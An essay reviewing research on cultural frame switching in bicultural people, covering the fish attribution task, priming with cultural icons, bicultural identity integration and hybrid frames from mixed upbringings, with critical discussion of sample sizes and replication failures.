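# Cultural Frame Switching in Biculturals as a Model of Holding Two Worldviews

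## Two cultures in one person, and the question about two worldviews

Cultural frame switching is a change in which of two cultures guides a person's judgement, triggered by a cue such as a picture, a language or the people in the room. Psychologists study it in people who have absorbed two cultures through migration, upbringing or life in a mixed society. They look for its effects on how those people explain events, describe themselves and rank their values. In 2000, Hong, Morris and colleagues quoted a Mexican American student who was American at school and Mexican again at home.

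The student was describing an identity. Psychologists who study frame switching make the larger claim that ways of thinking change along with identity, so one person could give two different answers to the same question on the same day. Early studies in cultural psychology mostly compared one group of people with another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* that researchers have found evidence of the same differences within individuals only since 1997.

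### Bicultural, bilingual, frame and prime

Nguyen and Benet-Martínez (2007), in *Biculturalism Unpacked*, ask whether a European American who speaks Spanish, eats Mexican food and has a Mexican American spouse is bicultural. The answer depends on the definition. The loosest definitions include anyone whose background involves two cultures, such as an immigrant, an exchange student or a child of parents from two ethnic groups. That covers a great many people, since 19% of Americans spoke a language other than English at home in the census figures they cite. Their own definition, which the experiments require, is stricter. A bicultural person has been exposed to two cultures and has internalised both, which means absorbing their concepts and assumptions well enough to think with them.

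Birthplace and language don't reliably show whether this has happened, and it can happen unevenly. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez give the example of a Jewish American who speaks and behaves like other Americans but whose values and identity are thoroughly Jewish. They also say "bicultural" can describe someone with any two cultures, including professional and generational ones, though their review covers only ethnic cultures.

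Being bilingual is different from being bicultural. Someone who learned good English at school in Copenhagen and has never lived among English speakers has two languages but one culture. A grandchild of Korean immigrants may speak only English but have absorbed much of Korean family life. The difference seems to matter for switching. In *Bicultural bilinguals*, Purpuri and colleagues describe a study of bilingual Hispanic American women in which changing the language altered how the women interpreted advertisements, but only if they were also bicultural. One study is limited evidence, but it suggests that a language can only evoke a culture the speaker already has.

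A frame is a set of linked concepts and assumptions through which a person interprets events. A prime is a cue that an experimenter gives before a task to bring certain ideas to mind. Wang and colleagues, for example, showed some participants an American flag or a knife and fork, and others a Chinese dragon or chopsticks, before a seemingly unrelated task. Some primes can affect anybody. A short writing exercise about oneself or one's relationships is enough to shift how people describe themselves. The narrower claim about biculturals is that symbols of a culture should move a person towards that culture's way of thinking only if the person has internalised that culture.

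### The fish task

Most of the experiments measure one habit of thought, how people explain behaviour. An internal attribution explains a person's action by their own traits, as in "she left the group because she is independent." An external attribution explains it by pressure from the group or the situation, as in "she left because the others drove her out."

In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) built a task with almost no content around this distinction. They showed students in China and the United States animations of a blue fish swimming in a lake near a group of other fish. In some scenes the blue fish joined the group, and in others it swam away or the group caught up with it. The students then rated how far internal and external factors seemed to influence its behaviour. The scenes were ambiguous, because a fish in front of a group might be leading it or fleeing it. Chinese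 students leaned towards the external explanation and American students towards the internal one. Later experimenters often used a single picture of one fish swimming apart from the rest, and asked viewers whether it was leading the others or being chased by them.

Morris and Peng also showed scenes of a circle and a rectangle, and the two groups of students did not differ in how they rated these. This is the most informative result in the study, because if the Chinese students had merely preferred one end of a rating scale, or had seen outside forces at work in all movement, their ratings of the shapes should have differed from the Americans' too. Morris and Peng argued that the groups differ in their implicit theories of social behaviour, the assumptions about why people act that each person picks up from experience and upbringing. They argued that theories stressing personal character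 are more common in individualist societies than in collectivist ones.

Morris and Peng found the same pattern in explanations of murder. One of their studies compared murder reports in the *World Journal*, a Chinese-language newspaper, with reports of similar murders in the *New York Times*. According to *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, a later study of moral judgement in Seoul and Los Angeles, the Chinese-language reporters wrote more about circumstances, such as the killer's isolation from his community, a bad relationship with the victim or the availability of guns. The American reporters wrote more about the killer's aggressive personality. In Morris and Peng's survey, Chinese and American respondents also differed in how they weighed such causes for recent murders, and in whether they thought a change in the situation might have prevented the murders.

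Wang and colleagues call the national difference fairly well founded and point to a recent replication by Cao and colleagues. The task list for that project, *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, includes an adult attribution task taken from Morris and Peng. In that task, participants explain the motives of the main character in a crime story, and the fish task is not on the list. The newer support is therefore for explanations of crime, and anyone who relies on the fish task has to assume that both tasks measure the same habit. The difference is also one of average tendency. As Wang and colleagues remark, it would be hard to believe that Americans are incapable of giving an external explanation. Every viewer can give either kind of explanation, and culture affects which one comes first.

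The answer format is a further difficulty in research on people with two cultures. On a single scale from "leading" to "chased", a viewer who sees good reasons for both has to answer somewhere in the middle, and so does a viewer who sees no reason for either. Early biculturalism questionnaires had the same flaw. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez describe an item that asked people whether they mixed mostly with their own ethnic group, mostly with the majority, or with both equally. A person with many friends in both groups and a person with hardly any in either would choose the same middle answer. Wang and colleagues changed the fish questions to measure internal and external explanations separately, which at least lets someone endorse both.

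Hong and colleagues used the fish task, previously a way to compare nations, to study individuals. They showed Hong Kong students cultural pictures before the task and reported that the students gave more external explanations for the fish's behavior after Chinese pictures than after Western ones. Later replications have put this result in doubt.

### Older accounts of the bicultural person

Social scientists had been describing people with two cultures for decades before the fish task existed, and their early accounts were gloomy. In 1928 the sociologist Robert Park used the term "marginal man" for someone who shares intimately in the life of two peoples but belongs fully to neither. *Robert Park's Marginal Man*, a history of the idea, quotes his definition, "a man on the margin of two cultures and two societies". Park attributed this position to the man's unwillingness to break with his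 own past and to the racial prejudice that kept him from a place in the new society.

Some biculturals still describe themselves in terms similar to Park's. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez quote a 19-year-old Indian American who felt both special and confused, because her two cultures disagree about dating and marriage and "you have to choose one or the other". Another person they quote had no such trouble, and described having several cultural identities that come together or move apart as the situation requires.

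By 1993 there were several alternatives to the picture of a person torn between two cultures. That year LaFromboise, Coleman and Gerton reviewed the main models of what happens to someone who acquires a second culture, which Zhang, Xie and Luo (2022) summarise in *Deep Cross-Cultural Reconstruction Process in the Context of Cultural Potential*. In the assimilation model, the person gives up the first culture for the second and feels alienated until the new society accepts them. In the acculturation model, the person becomes competent in the new culture, but others still see them as a member of the old one. In the more hopeful alternation model, the person understands both cultures, changes behaviour to suit the setting and belongs to both without having to choose. In the multicultural model, the person keeps a positive identity in the home culture while taking part in a larger society of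 several groups, with disconnected public and private identities. In the fusion model, the cultures merge into a new one, and Nguyen and Benet-Martínez give Chicano culture as an example.

These models concern identity and behaviour and were not developed for the fish task, but some of them imply predictions about it. A fully assimilated immigrant should answer as the majority does, whichever pictures come first. Someone who alternates between cultures should give answers that change with the pictures. Someone whose cultures have fused should give much the same answer every time, though it might be one that neither parent culture would have produced. A steady answer could therefore come from a person with one culture or from a person who has fused two.

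Nguyen and Benet-Martínez object to treating "fused" and "alternating" biculturals as two kinds of people, because the first term describes how someone experiences an identity and the second describes what someone does. The same person can be both. Their example is a bisexual person who feels that the heterosexual and homosexual sides of life form a harmonious whole but behaves differently in straight and gay company. The objection is a good one, and it applies to self-reports in general, since we can't tell from a person's account of feeling whole or torn how their judgement will respond when the cue changes. Grosjean (2024), in *Bilinguals Who Are Also Bicultural*, likewise describes biculturals as people who both adapt and blend. They take part in both cultures, adjust to each at least in part, and combine aspects of the two. Where they are on a given day, between a monocultural mode and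 a bicultural one, depends on the situation.

### What it means to hold a worldview

The older models leave open what the Mexican American student thinks. The student may hold two worldviews all day, with the setting determining which one is in use. The student may instead hold only one worldview at a time and switch to the other on the way home. Or the student may believe only one and have become very good at talking in terms of the other. In all three cases, the student would give different answers at school and at home, so a shift in answers alone cannot show which case is correct.

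The question is difficult partly because "holding" a worldview can mean at least three things. A person can know a worldview well enough to report what its adherents think. A person can also reason from it, which takes more, because they have to work out what it implies about cases nobody has explained to them. Finally, a person can believe it. An anthropologist may know a people's account of illness in detail, and even use it to diagnose a neighbour, but still take antibiotics because they don't believe the account.

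Research on biculturals gives reasons to keep these apart. *Multicultural Identity and Experiences* (Benet-Martínez, 2016) separates the study of the multicultural mind (how people acquire and use cultural knowledge) from the study of the multicultural self (what they make of it as an identity), because learning a culture does not always lead to identifying with it. Identifying with a people also differs from sharing its beliefs, since someone can be loyal to a people and think many of its customary explanations wrong. The same chapter cites research finding that, among people who identify strongly with a group, the group's norms affected their intentions more than their own attitudes did. *Culture as Common Sense* (Zou, Tam and colleagues) proposes that a culture can influence someone through personal beliefs or through a sense of what everybody else believes. When a student who has just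 looked at a Chinese dragon says that the others are chasing the fish, the reason may be that it looks that way to the student, or that this is what people around here would say.

The cartoon fish are a weak test of whether someone holds conflicting beliefs. There is no fact about whether a cartoon fish is fleeing, so someone who says on Monday that it is leading and on Tuesday that it is being chased has not contradicted themselves. Morris and Peng's murder questions are a stronger test, because a different situation either would have prevented a particular killing or would not have. A person who says yes in one setting and no in another has given two answers that cannot both be true, and philosophers disagree about what such a person believes.

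The other half of the question is what it would mean to join the two worldviews. They might merge into a hybrid frame, a single outlook formed from both cultures that does not change with the cue. They might stay distinct while the person comes to feel that they are in harmony. Or the person might integrate them in judgement, reaching one conclusion that draws on both and saying when and why each applies. Such a person might say of a murder that the killer's temper explains why a quarrel turned violent, and that his isolation explains why nobody stepped in. This is a stricter sense of "integration" than the one used in acculturation research, where Nguyen and Benet-Martínez use the word for involvement and identification with both cultures, so someone who alternates between the two without ever connecting them would still count as integrated.

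The same questions arise for people fluent in two accounts of the risks from artificial intelligence. Each account has its own concepts and assumptions about what needs explaining, and the same person may reason from one with some colleagues and from the other with others. Anyone who relies on that person's advice has reason to ask whether they believe both accounts, believe one of them, or are only practised at speaking for each.

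## The case that both frames are held and take turns

Along with the Hong Kong experiments with cultural pictures, Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000) proposed in *Multicultural Minds* that a bicultural person keeps both cultures' explanations of events in memory and uses whichever one the surroundings have brought to mind. They called this a dynamic constructivist approach. It is constructivist because people build the meaning of an event from knowledge they already have, and dynamic because the knowledge that comes to mind changes from moment to moment.

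### Many small theories

Cross-cultural psychologists had often treated a culture as one general outlook, such as individualism, that shapes how its members see everything. Hong and colleagues thought that people absorb something much looser, a network of specific pieces of knowledge. Hong's co-author Chi-yue Chiu draws such a network in an undated set of slides, *Advances in culture priming research*. It links a central concept, "American culture", to many kinds of items, including how to do certain things, what certain sorts of people are like, how events usually go and what the norms are. Some links are stronger than others. A bicultural person has two of these networks.

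If this is right, "two worldviews" is a slightly misleading name for what the person has. Someone might have absorbed an American theory of why businesses succeed and a Chinese theory of what children owe their parents, and have no competing theory on either subject. Conflict arises only where the person has absorbed theories of the same subject from both cultures. The fish task tests one such subject, where the American theory of individual character competes with what psychologists call a belief in group agency, the idea that groups also act and that individuals respond to what the group does.

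Hong and colleagues argue that a person can possess two conflicting theories, but that such theories "simply cannot simultaneously guide cognition". Their account depends on this difference between possessing a theory and being guided by it. Similarly, someone who knows two ways home can walk only one of them on a given evening, and an observer who follows them once will learn nothing about the other.

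### From the cue to the interpretation

Hong and colleagues took their mechanism from research by Tory Higgins and others on how stored knowledge comes into use, which first requires that a person has the knowledge. Wang and colleagues noticed that researchers had hardly tested this requirement, because every study they could find used only people expected to be bicultural. The images themselves might affect anybody. An earlier study had found that photographs of Japanese streets, which are visually busier than American ones, shifted viewers' style of thinking whatever the viewers knew about Japan. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the picture experiment on mainland Chinese students and on adults born before China began opening to the West in 1978. The students' explanations changed with the pictures and the older adults' did not, as the account predicts, although the two groups differ in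 much besides their exposure to the West.

In someone who has the cultural knowledge, the process starts with a cue. Cultural icons such as the Statue of Liberty make good cues because they are connected to much of what a person knows about a culture. Activation then spreads through the network from the icon to the central concept, and on to ideas that the icon doesn't depict. For someone raised among Americans, for example, the American flag may be only a few links away from a theory of behaviour.

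In a set of slides, Chiu describes an experiment that tested this step without asking participants for their opinions. Chinese Americans in California read a sentence, such as one about turkey and cranberries being traditional food for a holiday in November, or one about an emperor who had an underground army of clay warriors made. They then saw a single word and had to say whether it had been in the sentence. The key words were values like "freedom" and "obedience", which had not been in the sentence, so the correct answer was no. If the sentence had brought the value to mind, saying no should take slightly longer. The participants were slower to reject American values after American sentences and Chinese values after Chinese ones. Slides are a limited source, but the method is good, because it would be hard for participants to guess what the experimenters wanted and adjust their response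 times by a fraction of a second to match.

Activation changes a theory's accessibility, meaning how readily it comes to mind. Using a theory every day keeps it accessible in any setting, while a recent cue makes a less-used theory more accessible for a short time. When people next meet something ambiguous, they are more likely to interpret it with whichever theory is most accessible.

An accessible idea also has to fit what is being judged before it affects the judgment. In 1977 Higgins and two colleagues showed people trait words and then, in what looked like a separate task, had them read about a man who planned to cross the Atlantic in a sailing boat. Readers who had seen "adventurous" formed a better impression of him than readers who had seen "reckless". Words that were just as flattering or unflattering but unrelated to his behaviour, such as "neat", did not have this effect. Psychologists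 call this fit applicability. Hong and colleagues expected cultural theories to work the same way, so a Chinese picture might make the group agency theory accessible but still not affect how someone explains a thunderstorm.

Interpretation comes last, once the group agency theory is both accessible and applicable. A viewer looking at one fish ahead of several others then sees the others chasing it. The viewer may be unaware of having chosen between two explanations.

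### The pictures and the fish

Hong, Chiu and Kung published the first picture experiments in 1997, and the 2000 article made them famous. *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) gives the most complete account of their figures and reports six failed attempts to reproduce the effect. Hong Kong students saw eight icons of American culture, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, eight of Chinese culture, such as a dragon and the Great Wall, or neutral pictures, such as clouds. They then looked at a picture of one fish swimming in front of a group and rated why it was there on a 12-point scale, from very confident that the others were chasing it at the low end to very confident that it was leading them at the high end.

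The average rating was 6.28 after Chinese pictures, 6.74 after neutral ones and 7.22 after American ones. The midpoint of the scale is 6.5, so participants who saw Chinese pictures leaned very slightly towards the external explanation, and those who saw American pictures leaned somewhat further towards the internal one.

Published accounts differ on how many students took part in this experiment. Hong and colleagues give 303, while Wang and colleagues give 75 for both the 1997 study and the 2000 one. The number determines whether the result can be distinguished from chance. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. With 303 students in three equal groups, the gap between the Chinese and American groups is about 2.7 times its standard error, above the roughly 2 that psychologists normally require. With 75 students it is only about 1.3 times, which chance could easily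 produce. The larger number is probably right, since the smaller one fits a different experiment in the series.

In that experiment the students explained the fish in their own words. The share who gave an internal explanation was 52% after Chinese pictures, 72% after neutral ones and 84% after American ones. These percentages correspond exactly to 13, 18 and 21 students in groups of 25. With those counts, a chi-square test across the three groups gives a p-value of about .046, so differences this large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. If one more student in the Chinese group had given an internal explanation, the result would have missed the usual threshold of .05. The difference between the Chinese and American groups is clearer when they are compared directly, but it is still only eight students.

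The evidence is weaker still because, according to Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, the experimenters assigned whole classes to pictures, which they showed on a large screen at the front of the room. Students in the same class share a subject and a teacher, and they may think alike for reasons unrelated to the pictures. The calculations above treat every student as an independent case, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

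A third experiment used a story about people instead of fish. 234 pupils read about an overweight boy who breaks his diet, and rated separately how far his character and his social situation accounted for it. Pupils shown Chinese pictures gave more weight to his social situation than those shown American pictures, but the weight given to his character did not differ. If one theory simply replaced the other, internal attribution should have fallen as external attribution rose. The fish experiments could not have separated the two, because they used a single scale on which any move towards "chased" was also a move away from "leading". Both cultures may blame a lack of self-control when someone breaks a diet, in which case there was no conflict on that point for the pictures to reveal. Hong and colleagues' idea of local theories allows for this, but it means that a "switch" can be a change in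 one theory while another stays in use.

The pictures also affected values. Wang and colleagues recount that Hong Kong students endorsed Chinese values more after seeing Chinese icons. In a separate study, Americans endorsed independence more strongly after seeing their own flag. These Americans were not switching between cultures, so the same mechanism seems to work in people with only one culture. Bicultural people differ in having a second cultural network that a cue can activate.

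### How much switching the experiments observed

Each student in these experiments saw one set of pictures and explained the fish once, so the experimenters did not observe anyone switching frames. The claim that one person can use either frame is an inference from differences between groups. This is reasonable because randomly assigned groups should be alike in everything except the pictures, so a difference between them means that some students would have answered differently had they seen the other set. The inference is less secure when a limited number of classes, rather than hundreds of individuals, are randomly assigned.

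If we take the percentages at face value, the difference between 52% and 84% means that at least about a third of the students were open to either kind of explanation, depending on the pictures. But about half gave an internal explanation even after the Chinese pictures, and 16% gave an external one after the American pictures. The ratings overlapped even more. A random student who saw the American pictures would have a higher rating than a random student who saw the Chinese pictures about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean that the pictures made no difference. So a cue made one frame somewhat more likely to guide a judgement, which is a much less complete change than the phrase "frame switching" suggests.

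The experiments give even less support to the claim that two conflicting theories cannot guide a judgement together. The single scale could not record that a student saw good reasons for both explanations, and coders had to count each written answer as internal or external. Hong and colleagues assumed that the theories take turns. That is a natural assumption about a quick glance at an ambiguous picture, but their fish experiments could not have disproved it.

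The neutral pictures also show roughly what people do without a cue. In the 1997 ratings the neutral group fell halfway between the other two, but in other studies it did not. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in mainland China in which students who saw neutral pictures described themselves much as those who saw Chinese pictures did, and only the American pictures made a difference. That would make sense if people in Beijing already use the Chinese frame most of the time, so that a picture of a dragon adds little. Students in Hong Kong in the 1990s, who lived with daily reminders of both cultures, may not have had a clear default.

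### When an accessible theory has no effect

A cultural cue changes how people explain an event only in some situations. In *Boundaries of Cultural Influence*, Hong, Benet-Martínez and colleagues (2003) tested the limits of the effect by varying how clearly the fish display set an individual against a group. Hong Kong students saw either a front fish that was a different colour from the others or fish that were all the same colour. When the colours differed, students gave fewer external explanations, such as group pressure, after American pictures than after Chinese or neutral ones. The cultural pictures made no difference when all the fish were the same colour.

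Their explanation is applicability. The group agency theory is about how a group influences an individual, so a viewer who sees only "some fish" has nothing to apply it to. This may also explain why the earlier experiments worked. In Chiu's description of the 1997 study, the question is why the red fish swims ahead of the others, which suggests that the front fish already stood out.

Applicability makes the account more precise, but it could also make it too easy to defend. After any experiment that finds no effect, someone can say that the theory was accessible but didn't apply. The 2003 experiment avoids this problem because the researchers varied the colours and predicted which version would show the effect. The same explanation would be much less convincing if it came after the result.

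The need for closure is the wish to have a definite answer and stop deliberating, and it tends to grow under time pressure. Chiu, Hong and colleagues (2000), in *Motivated cultural cognition*, found that it strengthens reliance on whatever theory a culture has supplied. North Americans with a greater need for closure explained events more by the dispositions of individuals, but not more by the dispositions of groups. Chinese participants with a greater need for closure relied more on group dispositions, but not more on individual ones. This pattern is more specific than a tendency for Westerners to look for internal causes and Chinese people for external ones, because the Chinese participants were also explaining events by character, but the character of the group.

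This study compared people from two cultures, but extending its findings to someone who has both seems fair. A bicultural person should rely heavily on whichever theory is accessible when they have to answer at once, and have more opportunity to think of the other when they can wait. If so, quick judgements of cartoons may show cultural influence at close to its strongest.

People may also respond to the cue itself. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales cite research in which participants who were aware of a prime, or found it unpleasant, moved in the opposite direction, which psychologists call contrast. Some biculturals who feel that their cultures are in conflict also respond this way. Awareness is a concern here because the cues were obvious. In the procedure that Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales followed with the original materials, students saw each picture for 20 seconds and then wrote ten statements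 about the culture they had just seen. After writing ten statements about American culture, students would know it was on their minds. Some might correct for it when they came to the fish, and others might take it as a hint about what the experimenter wanted to hear. The account explains the first response as contrast, but it does not specifically explain the second.

### Choosing one's own cues

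Hong and colleagues pointed out that people help control which of their cultural theories are accessible, because they largely choose what surrounds them. An immigrant who wants to adapt quickly can seek out the new country's symbols and situations. An expatriate who is afraid of losing the old ways of thinking can fill the flat with things from home. Both expose themselves over months to the kind of cues that an experimenter presents in a few minutes.

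Ordinary furnishings seem to work as cues. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers hung three bamboo decorations on the walls of one room and seven Christmas cards in another, and found effects on participants' cultural styles. The study makes self-priming plausible but does not test it, because the researchers chose the decorations. Since people decorate for many other reasons, a test would have to show that they choose their surroundings with some sense of how those surroundings will affect their thinking, and that the effect then follows.

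If people do prime themselves, they gain only indirect control over which frame they use. They can't decide to find an external explanation more convincing, but they can decide to spend an afternoon with an aunt who explains everything that way. A theory that cues bring to mind every day becomes easy to bring to mind without them, so years of choosing one kind of company could change which frame a person falls back on. The other theory would then be harder to bring to mind, and friends might conclude that the person had given it up, though on this account a trip home or a funeral might still bring it back.

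### Two theories that never meet

On this account, the Mexican American student who was American at school and Mexican at home has both sets of theories all day, and they last as other knowledge does. Walking through the school gate removes neither set, but it changes which theories are accessible and so which will shape the next judgement. A shift in the student's answers is therefore no sign that the student has changed their mind.

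But a person can possess a theory in this sense without believing it. The theory only has to be in memory and able to shape an interpretation when a cue brings it up. When Zou and colleagues made one of a bicultural person's cultures salient, the person's judgements followed their perception of that culture's consensus. The picture experiments cannot distinguish this from personal belief, because either would produce the same rating.

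The account also includes no step at which the two theories are compared. A cue activates one of them, the person uses it if it fits, and the other is unchanged. Even activating both at once does not necessarily combine them. Chiu reports an experiment in which 58 White American students saw an American advertisement either alone or next to a Chinese advertisement for the same product. Seeing both made them more inclined to sort what they knew by culture. This suggests a sharper boundary between the cultures rather than a blend, but only tentatively, because the students were not bicultural.

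This matters most for questions like Morris and Peng's about murder, where opposite answers cannot both be true. A bicultural person could say at work that a change in the killer's circumstances would have made no difference, because the man was violent by nature, and say at a family dinner that he would never have done it if his relatives had stood by him. To notice the contradiction, the person would have to remember the first answer while giving the second, and to resolve it they would have to ask which theory fits the case better. People can do both, but the account does not describe the abilities they would need. Without those abilities, a person could keep both explanations for decades and give each one in a different setting.

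## The case that the two can merge or come to feel compatible

Hong and colleagues' account applies to every bicultural person in the same way. On this account, the Indian American student who felt she had to choose one culture or the other has the same two networks of cultural knowledge as someone who moves between cultures without strain, and differs only in how she feels about having them.

Later research suggests that a cultural cue affects people's judgement differently depending on how well they feel their two cultures fit together. Some people may not switch between cultural frames at all, because their two cultures merged into a single frame while they were growing up.

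### Conflict and distance

Bicultural identity integration (BII) is how far a bicultural person feels that their two cultural identities are in harmony and overlap. Like people high in BII, people low in BII identify with both cultures, but they see the two as opposed and often feel it would be easier to pick one.

Benet-Martínez and Haritatos (2005), in *Bicultural Identity Integration (BII)*, tested a questionnaire for measuring this. Their 133 participants were Chinese immigrants in a Midwestern college town who considered themselves bicultural and had spent at least five years each in a Chinese society and the United States. They rated their agreement with eight statements. Four were about distance (the opposite of overlap), such as "I keep Chinese and American cultures separate" and, scored in reverse, "I feel part of a combined culture". The other four were about conflict (the opposite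 of harmony), such as "I feel caught between the Chinese and American cultures".

Benet-Martínez and Haritatos found that how much distance people felt between their two cultures was unrelated to how much conflict they felt, though they had expected the two to rise together. They give the correlation as .02 in one place and −.07 in another, and with 133 people neither figure is distinguishable from zero. So one person can keep the two cultures well apart without feeling conflict between them, while another can feel thoroughly Chinese American and still feel torn whenever a parent and a boss want different things.

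Distance was related mainly to how much American culture a person had absorbed. Participants reported more distance if they had come to the United States later in life or used less English. So did those who were less open to new experience, preferred to keep to their own group, or lived where few people shared their background. Conflict was almost unrelated to years in the country or use of English. It was higher among people who were prone to anxiety, had experienced discrimination, or had quarrelled with Americans or their own relatives over cultural habits. Stress about speaking English contributed to both distance and conflict.

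Some of the findings about distance come from the wording of the statements. Anyone who agrees with "I am simply a Chinese who lives in North America" has more or less said that they don't identify with American culture, which helps explain the correlation of −.52 between distance and American identification. The findings about conflict are more informative, but their causal direction is uncertain because the participants answered everything in one sitting. Discrimination may make people feel torn between cultures, and people who already feel torn may also notice more slights.

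The statements are also very general. A person can be "conflicted between the American and Chinese ways of doing things" about marriage but not about work, yet can give only one rating to cover both. Benet-Martínez and Haritatos list this generality among their study's limitations and suggest that researchers ask about particular areas of life.

### Following the cue and defying it

The evidence that BII affects judgement comes from three earlier studies that Benet-Martínez and other colleagues published in 2002. They showed Chinese Americans pictures of Chinese or American icons, then asked them to explain an ambiguous social event. As Benet-Martínez and Haritatos describe the results, participants high in BII followed the cue, giving external explanations after Chinese icons and internal ones after American icons. Participants low in BII explained the event in a more American way after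 Chinese icons and in a more Chinese way after American ones. This reversal did not appear when the primes had nothing to do with culture, so these participants were not resisting primes in general.

Benet-Martínez and Haritatos compare the reversal to a 1969 novel by Philip Roth, whose protagonist feels particularly Jewish in the Midwest and conspicuously American in Israel. In their interpretation, people who feel that their cultures oppose each other react against what the setting seems to expect of them.

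This reversal is a contrast response, and it still requires two frames. Someone who gives an American explanation after looking at the Great Wall must have an American theory of behaviour to draw on. People low in BII therefore also alternate, but the cue shifts them toward the opposite frame. The finding complicates the account of how cues work, but it doesn't cast doubt on the idea that both frames are in memory.

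If half of a sample shifts toward the cued culture and half shifts away from it, the average response will hardly change, even though every participant responded. This could explain why some priming experiments found no effect. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales looked for this pattern in their Hong Kong data by checking whether the strength of participants' Chinese and Western selves predicted the direction of their responses, and found no support for it. Their check was indirect, since the strength of each cultural self is different from how well the two fit together, but it makes the explanation less plausible.

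The 2002 studies cannot show whether conflict or distance produces the reversal, because the researchers measured BII with a single rating that combined them. Participants rated a short self-description in which a bicultural person keeps the two cultures separate, feels conflicted about them, is "mostly just a Chinese who lives in America" and feels caught between the two. Someone who keeps the cultures separate without conflict would not know how to answer. When Benet-Martínez and Haritatos gave the same description to their 133 participants, the ratings correlated with both distance and conflict, and somewhat more strongly with distance. Reacting against a setting fits conflict better, because a person at peace with two separate cultures has no obvious reason to react against either.

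The low-BII participants in 2002 also tended to have weaker English and to identify less with American culture. Knowing less about American culture might explain a weak response to American pictures, but not a reversed one. What people want to be is a more promising explanation for the reversal. In *Identity motives and cultural priming* (2008), Zou, Morris and Benet-Martínez found that participants followed American cues if they identified strongly with American culture. Those who moved away from Chinese cues disidentified with Chinese culture, meaning that they defined themselves partly as not Chinese. The results did not support the rival explanation that unusually self-conscious people are the ones who move away from cues.

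Morris and Mok found a similar reversal in consumer tastes. According to Columbia Business School's summary of their research, people with an "integrated" self preferred Asian styles after seeing Asian symbols, while people with a "divided" self preferred American ones. This happened even when the researchers showed the symbols subliminally. People cannot deliberately correct for a symbol they did not consciously notice, so deliberate correction cannot explain all contrast responses.

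If wanting to keep one's distance from a group can change how someone explains an event, then the explanation partly expresses affiliation, as choices of clothes or food often do. When people explain someone's actions differently after seeing a cultural picture, the shift may therefore be weaker evidence of which theory they find convincing than it first seems.

Friedman and colleagues (2012) studied Taiwanese managers who had lived abroad and whose work gave them a practical reason to switch frames. Only those high in BII switched in line with the cue. Living in a second country may give people the knowledge they need for a second frame, but this evidence suggests it doesn't ensure that they will use that frame where it is expected.

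The term "alternating" can mislead, because older classifications of biculturals used it for people who keep two identities apart, which is different from letting one frame at a time guide judgement. The handbook chapter *Bicultural Identity Integration* matches those classifications to levels of BII, pairing "alternating" biculturals with low BII and "blended" ones with high BII. In the priming experiments, however, it was people high in BII whose judgements changed to match the setting.

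### One frame from a mixed home

A child with a Chinese mother and an Australian father may never experience the two cultures as separate, because both are present in the same home and often in the same conversation. In *Early immersive culture mixing*, Martin and Shao (2016) proposed that children in such homes develop one hybrid frame instead of two distinct ones. They called these people "innate" multiculturals, and those who acquire a second culture in some other way "achieved" multiculturals. A FutureLearn course page about their research lists multiracial people and the children of immigrants as typical innate multiculturals, and immigrants, international students and expatriates as typical achieved multiculturals.

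Martin and Shao compared how innate and achieved multiculturals explained behaviour and where they directed their attention. The achieved multiculturals switched between cultural frames, while the innate multiculturals answered consistently throughout. Martin and Shao took this consistency as evidence of a single, hybrid frame. The innate multiculturals also reported a more integrated cultural identity.

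This was a quasi-experiment, because people can't be randomly assigned to different upbringings. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how long they had lived in the majority culture. Children of immigrants have usually spent their whole lives in the country where their parents arrived as adults. They might give steady answers because the majority culture's frame has become dominant, rather than because the two frames have merged.

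A follow-up, *The Role of Early Immersive Culture Mixing in Cultural Identifications of Multiculturals* (Martin, Shao and Thomas, 2019), gives some support to both readings. In two studies of Chinese Australians, those with a more mixed upbringing identified more with a hybrid culture, as the theory predicts, and more with Australian culture, but not more with Chinese culture. Identity is only indirect evidence of how someone explains events, so it would be more useful to compare their explanations with those of people who have only one culture. If people from mixed homes have a mainly Australian frame, they should explain events as other Australians do, whatever the cue. With a hybrid frame, their explanations should fall between the Australian and Chinese patterns or differ from both.

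Martin and colleagues also found that a mixed upbringing predicted overlap between the two identities but had no clear link with harmony. This fits the finding that conflict and distance are independent, and makes sense, since a child can absorb both cultures at home while hearing the parents argue about them. The lack of a clear link with harmony also complicates the 2016 result. If the mixed-home group included both people who felt conflict and people who did not, a few may have shifted away from the cued culture while others shifted toward it. The average would then have stayed the same even if no one had a hybrid frame.

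Testing the same people under more than one condition would help show whether each person's answers change. In a thesis that includes the 2016 experiment, Martin reports a second study with this kind of design and a third study in a work context. Martin concludes that early mixing is associated with a hybrid frame. Because Martin developed the theory and ran all three studies, an attempt by an independent team to replicate the effect would be very useful.

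A different objection is that Hong Kong students switched frames in the original picture experiments. Chicago Booth's *Young Chinese people have become bicultural* reports that Wang and colleagues recently found the same with about 100 Hong Kong college students. Britain governed Hong Kong for more than 150 years, and Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales describe it as a place where people experience Eastern and Western cultures in a mixed way. If growing up amid two cultures merges them, these students should have been poor candidates for frame switching.

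A defender of the hybrid account can reply that the mixing has to happen at home. A student who spoke Cantonese with Chinese parents and met Western culture mainly at school and in films could have kept the two frames distinct, because each culture had its own setting. The young mainland Chinese who switched in Wang and colleagues' research probably learned about the West in much the same way. This reply is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing Hong Kong students from more and less mixed homes. The failed replications in Hong Kong don't settle the question, because switching would be absent if the students had a hybrid frame, if their Western frame was dominant, or if the original effect was never real.

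Research on how people describe themselves gives some indirect support for the idea of merging. In *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons*, Zhang, Noels and colleagues (2017) asked 81 Chinese Canadian students to rate themselves on 40 personality traits twice, once as they are with a close Chinese Canadian friend and once with a close European Canadian friend. Students who saw their identity as a blend of the two cultures gave more similar ratings, with a correlation of .31. Seeing little conflict between the cultures also went with more similar ratings, but this weaker correlation (.18) could have been due to chance. With so few students, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance too. Across four studies with various groups of bicultural Canadians, those with more integrated identities described themselves more consistently.

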